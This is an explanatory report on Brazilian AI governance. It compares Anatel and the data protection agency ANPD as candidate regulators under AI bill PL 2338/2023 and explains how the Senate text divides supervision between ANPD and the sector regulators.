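# Anatel's bid to become Brazil's AI regulator under PL 2338/2023

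## Anatel's powers and its earlier bid to supervise digital platforms

Anatel (Agência Nacional de Telecomunicações), Brazil's federal telecommunications regulator, has sought a leading role in supervising artificial intelligence while Congress debates PL 2338/2023, the AI bill. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 gave the coordinating role to the data protection authority, ANPD, and limited Anatel to overseeing AI in telecommunications. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Congress postponed the vote until after the 2026 elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, a July 2026 article on the business news site Startupi.

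### A regulator for a privatised telephone system

Congress created Anatel when the state was preparing to sell the telephone network, owned by the state company Telebras. Private companies would run the networks, and the government needed a body that could hold them to their contracts. An OECD chronology dates the General Telecommunications Law (Law 9.472) to July 1997, Anatel's own regulation to October of that year and the privatisation to July 1998.

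Anatel's main task at the time was to make sure that anyone who wanted a fixed telephone line could get one. Carlos Baigorri, an economist who joined Anatel in 2009 and was its president in 2023, said at a hearing on 22 August 2023 that people had traded lines on a black market, declared them on their tax returns and sold cars to buy them (Senado Federal, 2023).

Article 8 of *Lei nº 9.472, de 16 de julho de 1997* (Câmara dos Deputados, 1997) makes Anatel a "special autarchy", a public body linked to the Ministry of Communications but not subordinate to it. A president and four other directors decide by absolute majority. The President of the Republic nominates them, the Senate must approve them, and they serve five-year terms without reappointment. Only another law can abolish the agency.

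Anatel's financial autonomy is less complete. The agency administers Fistel, a fund that collects inspection fees, licence payments and fines from the industry, and article 15 bars limits on how much of its approved budget it may commit. But the annual budget law sets the size of that budget, and part of Fistel's revenue goes to the Treasury and to a fund for universal service. Anatel's *Modelo de Negócios*, a management summary for the end of 2024, gives a budget of R$640.42 million for that year. The agency committed R$629.40 million of this, about two-thirds of it to personnel. Anatel had 1,324 staff in service and a presence in all 27 capitals.

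Under article 19 of the 1997 law, Anatel licenses operators and the use of radio frequencies, writes the rules for both, certifies equipment and punishes breaches. Baigorri told the senators that every new rule goes through public consultation and that the agency has to answer every comment. He used the 2021 5G auction to explain how Anatel enforces a licence. The spectrum was worth about R$44 billion. Anatel took about R$4 billion in payment and the other R$40 billion as obligations to build coverage, for which the operators deposited financial guarantees. Anatel fines an operator that misses the schedule. If the operator still does not build, the agency can cash the guarantee and find someone else to do the work. The law also allowed Anatel to search for and seize goods, but the Supreme Court struck that power down.

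Anatel comes closest to regulating the internet when it orders network operators to block addresses. *Planos de atuação para regulação e estratégias do setor de telecomunicações* (Baigorri, 2023), a slide presentation to a Chamber committee on 8 November, describes a campaign against clandestine TV boxes, which decode pay television without a subscription. Technicians run the boxes in a laboratory, trace the servers that supply the programmes and decryption keys, and test a block in a controlled setting. Anatel then notifies network operators electronically, contacts the largest ones at once and monitors the result. Between February and November 2023 it carried out 29 operations and blocked 1,466 addresses. Anatel needs no authority over the servers' owners, because the operators that carry the traffic hold Anatel licences.

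Baigorri told the Senate that the Supreme Court also turns to Anatel when it wants to block Telegram or a website that spreads false news. According to SoloAzar's *Brasil* (2024), a report in the gambling trade press, an Anatel superintendent later told a congressional inquiry in December 2024 that the agency should have wider powers to block illegal betting.

### The limit of the telecommunications mandate

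Article 60 of the 1997 law defines telecommunication as the transmission, emission or reception of symbols, sounds, images or information of any kind by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means. A telecommunications service is the set of activities that makes it possible to offer telecommunication. Article 61 defines a "value-added service" as an activity that adds new uses to the telecommunications service that supports it, such as ways to access, store, present or retrieve information. The article expressly excludes value-added services from the category of telecommunications services and classes their providers as users of the network.

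Social networks and online chatbots fit that definition. Anatel can regulate the cable or radio link that carries a chatbot's output, but the 1997 law gives it no general power to license the chatbot, set rules for its training or fine the developer for the chatbot's effects on users. Congress would have to pass a new law to grant those powers.

Two provisions give Anatel some power over companies that are not operators. Article 61 guarantees value-added providers the use of the networks and lets the agency regulate the terms between them and the operators. Article 4 requires users to use networks and equipment properly, and a value-added provider counts as a user. In a press release of 18 May 2023, Anatel described how it had used article 4 to restrict abusive telemarketing and mentioned a call for public comments on possible rules for large users of telecommunications services. This reasoning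 can cover a company that floods the network with calls, but it is a weak basis for judging how a platform ranks posts or how an AI system scores a loan applicant.

### From telephones to the "digital ecosystem"

Anatel had by then begun to describe its work more broadly. Its strategic plan for 2023–2027 sets the mission of promoting connectivity and "digitalisation" to take Brazil into a "digital G20". Baigorri told the senators that this covered software, equipment, new technologies and applications as well as telecommunications services. He argued that the 1997 law belonged to the age of the fixed telephone, and Anatel had hired researchers at the University of Brasília to work out how to redesign the legal framework. A February 2024 report on regulation and innovation by the research centre Centro de Políticas, Direito, Economia e Tecnologias das Comunicações (2024) includes a chapter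 on Anatel as an "innovative" regulator that covers the digital ecosystem.

The plan's targets changed less than its vocabulary. In his November slides, Baigorri singled out five of the thirteen strategic targets: 5G coverage, fibre connections, customer satisfaction with fixed broadband, satisfaction with mobile service, and digital skills. None of the five concerns supervising platforms or AI. The shorter-term targets, though, included a project on the "regulatory challenges of the digital ecosystem". Anatel aimed to complete 67% of it by 2024 and had completed 46% by June 2023.

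Anatel's officials also gained experience of AI policy through international work, although they had little authority over AI in Brazil. The 1997 law makes Anatel the country's representative in international telecommunications bodies, under the coordination of the executive. The most important is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio spectrum and network standards, and Baigorri said that Anatel was representing Brazil there in debates on AI and the metaverse. His slides list the agency's support for the ITU resolutions behind AI for Good, a UN project, as well as an agreement with UNESCO that included a study of how Brazil was applying UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. In the same slides, he claimed that the agency's structure was sufficient to absorb new powers and that it needed only to rebuild its staff numbers.

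### The data protection authority and the AI bill

ANPD, by contrast, enforces the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), the 2018 general data protection law, which governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share personal data. The law also gives people a right to ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. ANPD can issue rules, investigate and impose fines. Its reach is much broader than Anatel's in that the LGPD applies across industries, but narrower in that an AI system that handles no personal data can fall outside the law. ANPD began as an "authority" and has since become an "agency". Its *Análise preliminar do Projeto de Lei nº 2630/20* examined how the platform bill might affect data protection and ANPD's own powers.

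Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the AI bill in May 2023. It would place duties on those who develop or use AI in any part of the economy, so the same law would cover a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a telecom operator that uses it to manage a network. A "competent authority" would apply the law where no sector regulator exists and keep existing regulators from contradicting one another. Pacheco's original text left the choice of agency to the executive. The Senate later placed the authority at the centre of a national system, the SIA.

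### The platform bill of 2023

Congress was already debating who should enforce another technology law, the platform bill PL 2630/2020, which Brazilians often call the "fake news bill". It would have set duties for social networks, search engines and messaging services. The Senate passed the bill in 2020, and it then remained in the Chamber of Deputies for almost three years. In April 2023 the federal government sent deputies a replacement text of 59 articles, according to IDP (2023), a Brasília law school that submitted comments on the bill. The news site Rede Onda Digital reported that the government wanted a new autonomous body to enforce the law, funded by a levy on social platforms and search engines.

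That body did not get through the Chamber. Deputies approved an urgent procedure for the bill on 25 April and expected to debate it on 2 May. On 27 April the rapporteur, Deputy Orlando Silva, announced that the text was ready except for the choice of supervisor, according to a headline in Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. The next day Silva told the site that either Anatel would open a department for digital networks, or the platforms would regulate themselves and the courts would punish violations. He still preferred a purpose-built agency, but too many deputies opposed it. He conceded that Anatel had no expertise in social networks and messaging services, but said nobody else did either.

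By this time Anatel was making its own case. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Órgão independente de supervisão das plataformas é essencial* (2023), a note from a coalition of more than fifty digital-rights and civil-society groups, cites a 27 April statement on the bill by Anatel's president as an example of the agency presenting itself as ready for the job. According to the coalition, members of Anatel's board also claimed that the agency was the only body in the federal executive already fighting fake news, because it had helped carry out the electoral court's blocking orders during the 2022 elections. On 1 May the newspaper *Valor Econômico* reported that Anatel "insists" (the newspaper's word) on regulating big technology companies and rejects the role of a "ministry of truth". ANPR (2023), the association of federal prosecutors, cited the article in a technical note on the options for a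 supervisor.

Baigorri set out the argument more fully at a University of Brasília seminar on 18 May, which Anatel reported in its press release. He said Anatel had the capacity and institutional maturity to put into effect whatever Congress approved. It already regulated towers and ducts, the equipment on them, the operation of networks, including routing and numbering, and the services that people buy. With its action on telemarketing, it had also begun to regulate how users behave on the network. Platform supervision would add to these existing powers. Baigorri also acknowledged that platforms are value-added services under article 61, not telecommunications companies. Anatel was therefore basing its claim on its experience and organisation, and needed Congress to grant it the authority.

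The coalition disputed that Anatel had the relevant experience. It pointed out that platforms lie outside Anatel's legal remit, and quoted the agency's earlier admission, in a 2021 book on content moderation, that it had no legal authority over content. This is a weak objection to a bill that would have changed the remit. Anatel's lack of expertise is a stronger objection, especially since Silva conceded it. An agency can learn to block a website on a judge's order without learning how to assess a platform's moderation system or its treatment of children.

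The coalition also criticised Anatel's record in telecommunications. In April 2023, a federal audit court had ruled that the agency lacked effective control over operators' investment commitments. Baigorri would tell the Senate that August that obligations of this kind were secure. The coalition also cited a dispute over public assets from the old telephone concessions, which were worth R$121 billion by the audit court's method but about R$17 billion according to Anatel. It argued that Anatel had a history of favouring the companies it regulates and might do the same for digital platforms, which are far richer. It also feared that new duties would distract Anatel from the unfinished work of connecting the country.

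The coalition also accused Anatel of neglecting its Advisory Council, which includes users and other social groups as well as representatives of Congress, the executive and the operators. Baigorri told the Senate in August that the agency was no "black box" and that he regularly had to answer to the council. Both claims can be true, because under the 1997 law the council gives opinions, reviews annual reports and may request information, but cannot overrule the board. The coalition wanted an independent agency alongside a council with decision-making power.

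EFF, a digital-rights organisation in the United States, also found that Anatel's mandate and record did not suit the job, though it accepted that the agency had the necessary legal independence. Silva's interviewer noted that the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), in which government, business, academia and civil society set guidelines for the Brazilian internet, considered the agency's apparatus inadequate. According to ANPR's note, the bar association instead proposed a self-regulatory body for the platforms, an advisory role for CGI.br, and a new council that could impose sanctions.

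Some opponents would not have accepted any of these bodies. On 2 May, the day of the planned debate, Congresso em Foco (2023) reported an objection from the PSDB, a centre-right party, that the bill would put speech under the control of the executive with or without a regulatory agency. The bill still had no supervisor, and the Chamber did not vote on it. Brasil de Fato reported that Google placed a line against the bill on its search page on 1 May and that Telegram sent a message against it to all its users in Brazil the following week. Telegram had to publish a retraction after a Supreme Court justice intervened. Silva, the rapporteur, blamed this pressure, and in Congresso em Foco's *Big techs praticaram abuso de poder contra PL das Fake News* (2023), published on 26 October, he accused the companies of abusing their economic power. The companies' campaign only partly explains the failure,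 since deputies had rejected a new agency before the campaign peaked and had not agreed on a substitute.

After the bill stalled, Baigorri told a Chamber committee on 17 August 2023 that Anatel was still prepared to regulate platforms if the law gave it the task, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's note *Anatel* (2023). Another bill, PL 2768/2022, dealt with the organisation and operation of platforms and would have named Anatel as the regulator. CGI.br (2023) issued a public note on the debate about that bill in November. CGI.br's report on its consultation about platform regulation has separate chapters on possible tasks for new bodies, for CGI.br and for Anatel, so CGI.br treated the choice of institution as open. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, set PL 2630 aside and announced a working group to write a new text.

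## What Anatel and ANPD each argued

Anatel and ANPD presented their views on AI supervision to the Senate on 24 October 2023, at a hearing of the CTIA, the temporary committee examining the AI bill. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, had requested a debate on regulatory models, including whether one authority or several should supervise AI. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 9ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) lists six speakers, including Abraão Balbino e Silva, Anatel's executive superintendent, who represented Baigorri, and Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD director, who represented the head of her agency.

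Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister who chaired the meeting, opened by suggesting that each agency handle AI in its own industry and that a central body, perhaps a council, gather the information and make decisions. He also warned that agencies must not interfere in one another's work, according to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

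### Anatel at the October 2023 hearing

Balbino began by saying that Anatel, created to regulate fixed telephones, had learned to regulate mobile phones, broadband and satellite services. He presented AI as the next step, arguing that it had grown out of information and communication technologies, statistics and computer science, and so belonged to the "digital ecosystem" that Anatel already followed. He had chaired the committee behind a UN resolution on encouraging AI development.

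He then discussed who could regulate AI. He recalled an unnamed official worrying about deepfakes in the following year's elections. Balbino replied that existing state bodies already had the powers to deal with such problems, and that nobody could, within a year, build a new body able to do it all. He said a regulator needs autonomy, time, institutional strength and staff with the right technical skills. It also needs a culture, meaning practices that an organisation keeps because they have worked. Anatel had spent 25 years developing one, and the Central Bank far longer.

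Balbino wanted the law to state principles and leave out detailed prohibitions. He wanted it to first require developers to be transparent about how they build algorithms and use data, so that regulators could audit AI systems and understand them before banning anything. He preferred this to a law that assigned roles from the top down. He argued that if Brazil restricted its own developers too much, Brazilians would end up using foreign systems with foreign biases.

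Balbino never asked for the lead role, and in the question session he advised the senators not to assign it yet. He said that no Western country had adopted a general AI law and that the European Union was still negotiating its own. Anatel was already discussing 6G mobile networks, which he expected in ten to twelve years with AI built in, and he warned that a restrictive rule written now might block them. Some AI systems, he said, would probably need approval or certification, as medicines do, but nobody yet knew which ones, and Congress was already arguing about who would certify them. He called this the tail wagging the dog and said that Congress needed more humility before it favoured "bodies A or B".

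In closing, Balbino said that a rule may take five or ten years to have any effect, while the body that Congress has designated or created matures enough to apply it. He did not name ANPD, but the point was awkward for the agency, which was less than three years old. Like Wimmer, he also asked Congress to coordinate its various bills on digital matters.

Balbino's testimony makes a good case for letting experienced regulators oversee AI in their own industries, but a much weaker one for placing Anatel above the others, because the Central Bank could have made most of the same arguments.

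### How openly Anatel claimed the role

Anatel's May 2023 press release shows that Baigorri had been explicit about platforms. He was more cautious about AI. Later that year, he spoke to Congress about Anatel's international work and its capacity to take on new powers, but his remarks did not amount to a request to coordinate AI regulation across the economy.

The Rio Times attributes a more direct claim to Baigorri in an undated report, written while the choice between the two agencies was still open. Without quoting him, it reported that he considered Anatel ready to regulate AI and mentioned AI's potential to raise productivity responsibly. Being ready to regulate AI is a smaller claim than being ready to lead its regulation, because if the law kept the sector regulators' powers, Anatel would supervise AI in telecommunications whichever agency led. It was the press that described Anatel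 as a candidate for the top position, while ANPD made its own claim to it in writing.

### ANPD's case

Wimmer, who spoke first at the hearing, began with the similarities between the AI bill and the LGPD. Both give people a right to an explanation and to a review of automated decisions, and both adjust an organisation's duties to the risk it creates. The AI bill's "algorithmic impact assessment" follows a similar method to the LGPD's data protection impact report, in which an organisation describes the risks of its data processing and the safeguards it uses. Organisations would have to report security incidents under the AI bill, as they already do under the LGPD, though Wimmer granted that an AI incident need not involve personal data. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) do Projeto* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) had already compared the two texts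 on rights and on high-risk systems.

She then said that ANPD was already dealing with Anatel, the Central Bank, the securities regulator and the health and education authorities, because the LGPD cuts across industries. In her view, it was a mistake to treat centralised and decentralised models as opposites. She argued that sector regulators know their industries best and could write their own AI rules within the law's general guidelines. A central authority would interpret those guidelines so that companies and citizens did not face conflicting readings.

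ANPD published its proposal, Technical Note 16/2023, on the day of the hearing. Wimmer explained that the executive would make AI policy and look after the national AI strategy, while a central regulator would interpret and apply the law. Sector regulators would meet in a permanent forum, an idea borrowed from the LGPD, and an advisory council would give the public a formal say.

Wimmer said that ANPD considered itself able to take this economy-wide view, but she conceded that the agency would have to be strengthened before its remit could be widened. It needed technical independence and autonomy in its administration and decisions, which the regulatory agencies and the competition authority, Cade, already had.

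ANPD made its case more directly the following May in *PL 2338* (2024), a set of amendments to the draft that Gomes had presented on 24 April. It called itself the most suitable body to lead AI regulation, citing its duty to uphold the constitutional right to personal data protection and its technical and regulatory expertise. DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024) dates the publication of the amendments to 8 May.

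The amendments would have made the competent authority much stronger:

- Only the competent authority could impose the penalties in the AI law. It would have to hear the sector regulator before using the most serious ones.
- On AI systems, its powers would prevail over the related powers of other public bodies.
- It would have the final word within the administration on what the law meant and on cases the law did not cover.
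- It would regulate the classification of high-risk systems in collaboration with the other regulators. ANPD proposed deleting a clause that let sector regulators make exceptions to the high-risk list.

Gomes's draft gave the authority full powers only in industries without a regulator of their own. ANPD objected that nobody could tell in practice where full powers ended and partial ones began. It wanted to replace this limit with a duty to consult the sector regulators.

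Under ANPD's amendments, if a mobile operator used AI to decide which customers could buy a phone on credit, Anatel would have a say in the rules, but the competent authority would settle what the AI law meant and only it could punish breaches. Wimmer had said in October that a central authority would not take away any regulator's powers. The amendments kept those powers but ranked them below the authority's own wherever the two overlapped. ANPD argued that a citizen's rights should not change completely from one industry to another.

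### How the two agencies compare

Anatel had the stronger claim on independence in 2023, as Wimmer conceded. ANPD's own amendments strengthened that claim by defining the competent authority as a body outside any ministry's chain of command, with financial autonomy and directors on fixed terms. The 1997 telecommunications law had already given Anatel most of these features, so the definition would not have excluded it. The gap has since narrowed because ANPD has become a regulatory agency.

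Neither agency would have been financially secure in the new role. ANPD proposed paying fines into a public fund for the defence of collective rights. This would remove any temptation to punish companies for the money, but it would leave the authority dependent on the government's budget. Anatel had its own fund but was already subject to the annual budget law.

Anatel was also the more established organisation, with more than 1,300 staff. But they already had telecommunications work to do, and Baigorri himself said the agency was short of people, so only part of this capacity would have been available for AI.

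ANPD's later record gives some support to Balbino's warning about young regulators. In a 2026 technical note, ANPD said its 2025–2026 regulatory agenda had started with 16 initiatives, ten of them left over from the previous two years. It had to revise the agenda in 2025, after the government put it in charge of enforcing the ECA Digital, a new law protecting children online. With this backlog, ANPD would have struggled to write AI rules for every industry as well.

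Balbino's 6G example shows convincingly that Anatel's engineers will need to understand AI that manages a network. But AI's origins in information technology do not make a telecommunications regulator competent to judge whether a bank's credit model discriminates. ANPD's work on automated decisions and impact assessments was closer to that kind of question. The agency had also opened a public consultation on a regulatory sandbox for AI, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision and with some freedom from the usual rules.

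Even so, ANPD lacked some of the expertise it needed. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported that the agency was still setting up an AI centre in September 2026. The centre was meant to provide the infrastructure and train the specialists ANPD needed to analyse AI systems, whether or not Congress passed an AI law.

ANPD's best argument was the breadth of its mandate. It already applied one law to hospitals, banks, shops and ministries, and the AI bill called for the same kind of work. Anatel had no comparable experience outside telecommunications and would have had to learn to regulate many sectors. More money and staff could fix much of ANPD's weakness.

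The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, was another argument against Anatel. Digital-rights groups had accused it in 2023 of favouring the telecom operators. ANPD supervises organisations in every industry, so no single industry has as much influence over it, though a few large technology companies are important to its work, as they would be to any AI regulator's. Government pressure could matter just as much, because the competent authority would also supervise AI in the public sector. ANPD gave this as a reason for protecting the authority's autonomy in the law.

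### The case against a central authority

Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's national mint, told the October hearing that neither agency should have the role. He thought creating a central authority for AI was counterproductive, even if it only coordinated other authorities.

Ferreira mainly argued that the bill defined its scope by technology, although the risks it was meant to control depend on how people use the technology. A faulty sensor or a conventional control program can make a self-driving car crash without any AI. An employer can discriminate with a simple rule that rejects Black applicants or women of childbearing age, and the bill would not cover that rule because it involves no machine learning. He concluded that the regulator responsible for each risk should deal with all its causes, and that rules for cars, medical devices and credit scores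 had little in common.

Ferreira also expected a central authority to worsen the overlap between regulators. One company may supply the data for an AI system, another the model and a third the product that people use, and these companies may answer to different regulators. He thought coordination was a task for the elected government and Congress, which had the democratic legitimacy for it. He also argued that detailed rules in a statute could be out of date within a year, while sector regulators could revise theirs without a new law.

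Ferreira was right that AI risks vary by industry, but his hiring example also shows the weakness of a purely sectoral system. Employers of every kind buy recruitment software, and no single industry regulator covers them all. The same is true of a general-purpose chatbot. Coordination by a ministry would not fill the gap either, because the ministry would be supervising the government's own use of AI.

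Business groups shared some of his doubts. Loren Spíndola, of the software association Abes, said there was no legal vacuum, since consumer law, the civil code and the LGPD already gave people remedies. She accepted principles for AI in general, but wanted specific rules to come from discussions with existing regulators about particular uses, such as self-driving cars. She also praised ANPD's sandbox, so her objection was more to the bill's design than to the agency.

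Hélio Ferreira Moraes, of the Brazil–Canada Chamber of Commerce, took a middle position. He feared that a single authority would judge health, insurance and finance by the same standards, and noted that some Brazilian authorities were already claiming powers over AI. But he could accept an authority with general powers over issues common to several industries if its members had varied backgrounds and it worked with the sector regulators.

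Balbino was closer to these critics than to Wimmer. Like them, he wanted a law based on principles and trusted existing regulators, and both Rodrigo Ferreira and Spíndola cited him with approval. The critics got part of what they wanted during 2024, when, according to Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, the Senate abandoned a centralised authority for a system that drew on the sector regulators' capacities. ABES's *Agenda Prioritária do Fórum* (2025), a business forum's list of priorities, still included avoiding regulatory overlap on AI between ANPD, the sector regulators and other branches of the state.

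### The government's choice

In early 2024 it was up to the federal government to choose the regulator. vLex's *AI regulations bill pending government clarification*, a press report from the weeks before Gomes presented his draft, named Anatel and ANPD as the main contenders. The government could have its choice written into the bill, or wait until the law was in force and name the agency in a provisional decree, which takes effect at once but needs the approval of Congress to last. Casa Civil, the office of the president's chief of staff, planned to make a recommendation to Gomes's team later that month.

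The 24 April draft named neither agency and left the designation to the executive. The clause meant to set a deadline for that decision was unfinished and gave no date or period. In its May amendments, ANPD proposed a deadline of 180 days from the law's publication, so that the law could not come fully into force without a regulator.

The Senate chose ANPD that December, and the executive later followed that choice. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), from the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), concerns a presidential message to Congress with rules for running the SIA, which the institute describes as a system led by ANPD.

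## How the Senate text divides supervision

The Senate made ANPD the competent authority but left much of the everyday supervision of AI to sectoral authorities. Anatel is one of them, although the supervision clauses do not mention it by name.

### From an unnamed authority to ANPD

The Senate committee had to consider both Pacheco's 2023 bill, which let the executive choose the competent authority, and PL 21/2020, an older Chamber bill that left AI rules to sector bodies with technical expertise. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, described his preliminary text as a synthesis of the two when he presented it on 24 April 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

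Gomes told the committee that the Central Bank was best placed to regulate AI in finance, and Anatel in telecommunications. But AI was also spreading through industries that had no regulator, so he wanted an authority to coordinate the system, without giving anyone a monopoly. His draft named no agency, but the executive had asked for ANPD, and Gomes said he looked favourably on the request, provided the agency was reconfigured and strengthened. He said the Netherlands had also used an existing body. Anatel's chances of becoming the coordinator were therefore already poor more than seven months before the Senate voted.

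*Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the report that followed in mid-2024, still left the formal choice of regulator to the executive. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have stopped the competent authority from updating the list of high-risk systems, because new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate. Senator Marcos Pontes had proposed a complete alternative text with a national AI council, but Gomes adopted only its general principles.

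Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, gives the later dates. Gomes read out a revised text on 4 July 2024, and the committee postponed its vote five days later. He presented further revisions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, the day the committee approved the bill. The full Senate passed it on 10 December, and four senators recorded their opposition. Gomes rejected every floor amendment that had not been withdrawn.

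Article 45 of the approved text names ANPD as the competent authority. ANPD's name must have entered the bill in one of the revisions between Gomes's mid-2024 report and the December vote. The Senate's record lists the amendments he accepted in each revision but does not describe the changes to the supervision clauses.

The sector regulators gained ground during the same months. The changes are visible in the approved clauses, which Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a law professor's opinion commissioned by Data Privacy Brasil, quotes at length:

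- **Serious incidents.** In the mid-2024 text, the competent authority set the deadline for reporting an incident and judged how serious it was. The approved text gives both tasks to the sectoral authorities.
- **Oversight of other regulators.** The competent authority lost its express powers to monitor how sector rules were applied and to comment on new ones while regulators were drafting them.
- **Settlements.** The competent authority could originally settle a case with a company on its own. It now has to act together with the sectoral authorities, which can also reach settlements without it.

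### Why naming an agency was awkward

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the President of the Republic may introduce certain bills, including those that create or abolish ministries and other public bodies. The Supreme Court has also applied this rule to laws that began in Congress and gave new duties to existing executive bodies. A law that breaks the rule remains unconstitutional even if the president signs it.

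Because the AI bill came from a senator, a company fined by ANPD could ask a court to strike down the agency's new duties if the bill became law with them in it. The executive had asked for ANPD, which showed political agreement, but the constitutional rule concerns who introduces the bill. Leaving the designation to the executive reduced the risk because Congress would not be choosing the agency.

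However, it did not remove the risk. Even the mid-2024 text gave new tasks to federal regulators, including Anatel, and set up a new council. The approved text goes further and expressly creates two public bodies, in articles 53 and 54. Gomes declared the bills formally constitutional because the Constitution lets Congress legislate on information technology. That answers whether Congress may pass a law on AI, but the report does not discuss whether a senator may propose these clauses. The President's later bill on the SIA could avoid the problem.

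### Who does what

The SIA has four parts under article 45: ANPD, the sectoral authorities, CRIA, and a committee of experts and scientists called Cecia. ANPD coordinates the system, but under article 4 no regulator is subordinate to another.

Article 46 sets out ANPD's work as coordinator. The agency issues general rules on AI for the whole country, while the sectoral authorities write the specific ones. With the other SIA members, it also makes binding general rules on what organisations must publish about their use of AI, how they carry out algorithmic impact assessments, and how they report serious incidents. It can sign agreements with other regulators on dividing their work, and it represents Brazil in international AI bodies under the executive's coordination. Article 49 adds the power to audit high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects.

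The sectoral authorities get their main powers from article 48. Each may regulate and inspect the development and use of AI, and impose penalties, within the area existing law assigns to it. It must follow ANPD's general rules when it writes its own. Under article 16, it also lists which uses in its industry are high-risk and which are not, and it receives and analyses the impact assessments.

CRIA is much weaker. Article 53 makes it a permanent forum where regulators and civil society work together to produce guidelines. ANPD coordinates CRIA, which can suggest action, commission studies and hold public debates. The article gives it no power to punish companies or settle a dispute between two regulators.

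Article 47 makes ANPD the "residual regulator" for economic activities that have no regulator of their own, and gives it full powers to write rules, inspect and punish. Palma warns that this role might extend to every unregulated activity in the country, including ones that do not exist yet, and that ANPD could end up with formal authority over them without regulating them in practice. The backlog on ANPD's regulatory agenda makes that a realistic concern.

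Sectoral authorities can therefore punish violations in their own industries, and ANPD can do so where there is no sectoral authority. Article 50 complicates this division. It lets the competent authority take preventive measures before or during a case, including fines to enforce an order, and has it write the procedure and criteria for penalties under the law. The article does not specify whether that procedure and those criteria bind the other regulators. Palma thinks imposing ANPD's procedure on the regulatory agencies would violate their autonomy, and she suggests limiting it to ANPD's own cases.

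ANPD received much less than it had asked for in its May 2024 amendments. It did not get the exclusive right to impose penalties, and its powers do not generally override those of other regulators. The sectoral authorities also kept their role in determining what counts as high-risk, a role ANPD had wanted to limit.

### What Anatel gets

Anatel has a role in supervision because article 4 defines sectoral authorities as federal executive bodies that regulate specific sectors "according to their legal competence", a definition it meets in telecommunications. It would write specific AI rules for operators, classify their systems by risk, receive their incident reports and punish violations. It could also run regulatory sandboxes, and article 18 would let it relax or waive some obligations.

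Anatel may be better prepared for this than most regulators. Palma says in passing, without offering evidence, that it has full institutional capacity to regulate AI. She also considers Anatel the regulator with the most relevant experience of settlements that replace a penalty with investment or other commitments. Article 48 allows such settlements in AI cases. But in 2023 the federal audit court criticized Anatel's control over operators' investments. This is a reason for caution, because a settlement is only useful if the regulator can check that the company keeps to it.

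The Senate text does not give Anatel the coordinating role or the power to make general AI rules. Article 48 limits the agency's AI powers to the area the law already assigns it, so social networks and chatbots would remain outside its general reach. Where no other sector regulator covers a chatbot, ANPD has the residual power. ANPD also approves codes of conduct for general-purpose AI under article 33.

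If Congress later passed a law putting digital platforms under Anatel, article 48 would extend the agency's AI powers to them without an amendment to the AI law.

The agencies' international roles could also conflict. ANPD would represent Brazil in "international AI bodies", but Anatel represents the country at the ITU, so it is unclear which agency should speak when the ITU discusses AI. The executive coordinates both agencies' international work, so it could decide case by case.

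### One operator with two AI systems

A mobile operator might use one AI system to route traffic through its network and another to decide which customers can buy a phone in instalments. The first is clearly part of telecommunications, but the second may not be.

| | Network traffic | Customer credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rules?** | ANPD sets general rules and Anatel specific ones (articles 46 and 48). | The same, if the sale counts as telecommunications. ANPD sets all the rules if the activity has no regulator (article 47). **Unclear.** |
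| **Who classifies the risk?** | Anatel lists high-risk uses (article 16), but ANPD may order a reclassification (article 12). **Unclear who prevails.** | Anatel or ANPD, depending on who regulates the activity. **Unclear.** |
| **Who investigates?** | Anatel. ANPD may join it, or carry out its own audit, if the system is high-risk (articles 48, 49 and 51). | Anatel or ANPD. ANPD may also audit the system if it has significant legal effects (article 49). |
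| **Who punishes?** | Anatel (article 48). | Anatel or ANPD under the AI law, and ANPD for any breach of the LGPD. **Unclear whether both could act on the same facts.** |

If the traffic system fails and cuts off a city's communications, including emergency calls, the operator reports the incident to Anatel under article 42. Anatel judges how serious it is and can order repairs. Even here the rules overlap, because ANPD writes the general reporting procedure while Anatel sets the deadline.

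It is harder to say whether the system was high-risk to begin with. The mid-2024 list covered AI used as a safety device in critical infrastructure, where a failure could injure people and interrupt essential services. Its examples were road traffic, water and electricity, not telecommunications, but they were not meant to be complete. A system that keeps emergency lines working would have had a much stronger case for inclusion than one that only finds less crowded routes for data, which would probably have fallen outside the description.

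Anatel might put a system on its list of uses that are not high-risk, and ANPD might then order a reclassification "in collaboration" with the sectoral authorities. Palma reads that phrase to mean that Anatel may give an opinion but cannot block the decision. Yet under article 16, sectoral authorities prevail on the technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets. One way to reconcile the two is to let Anatel decide about types of system and ANPD about individual ones. But ANPD could then override Anatel's list by reclassifying the systems on it one at a time.

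For the credit system, the first difficulty is identifying the activity the operator is engaged in. A credit check for a monthly mobile plan is part of selling a telecommunications service, which points to Anatel. If a finance company in the same group lends the money, the Central Bank has the better claim. If the operator sells the phone in instalments, as a shop might, there may be no sector regulator, and ANPD would supervise the system. The same software could be used for all three. Article 47 refers to economic activities without a regulator, not companies without one, so Anatel does not supervise the system merely because it regulates the operator.

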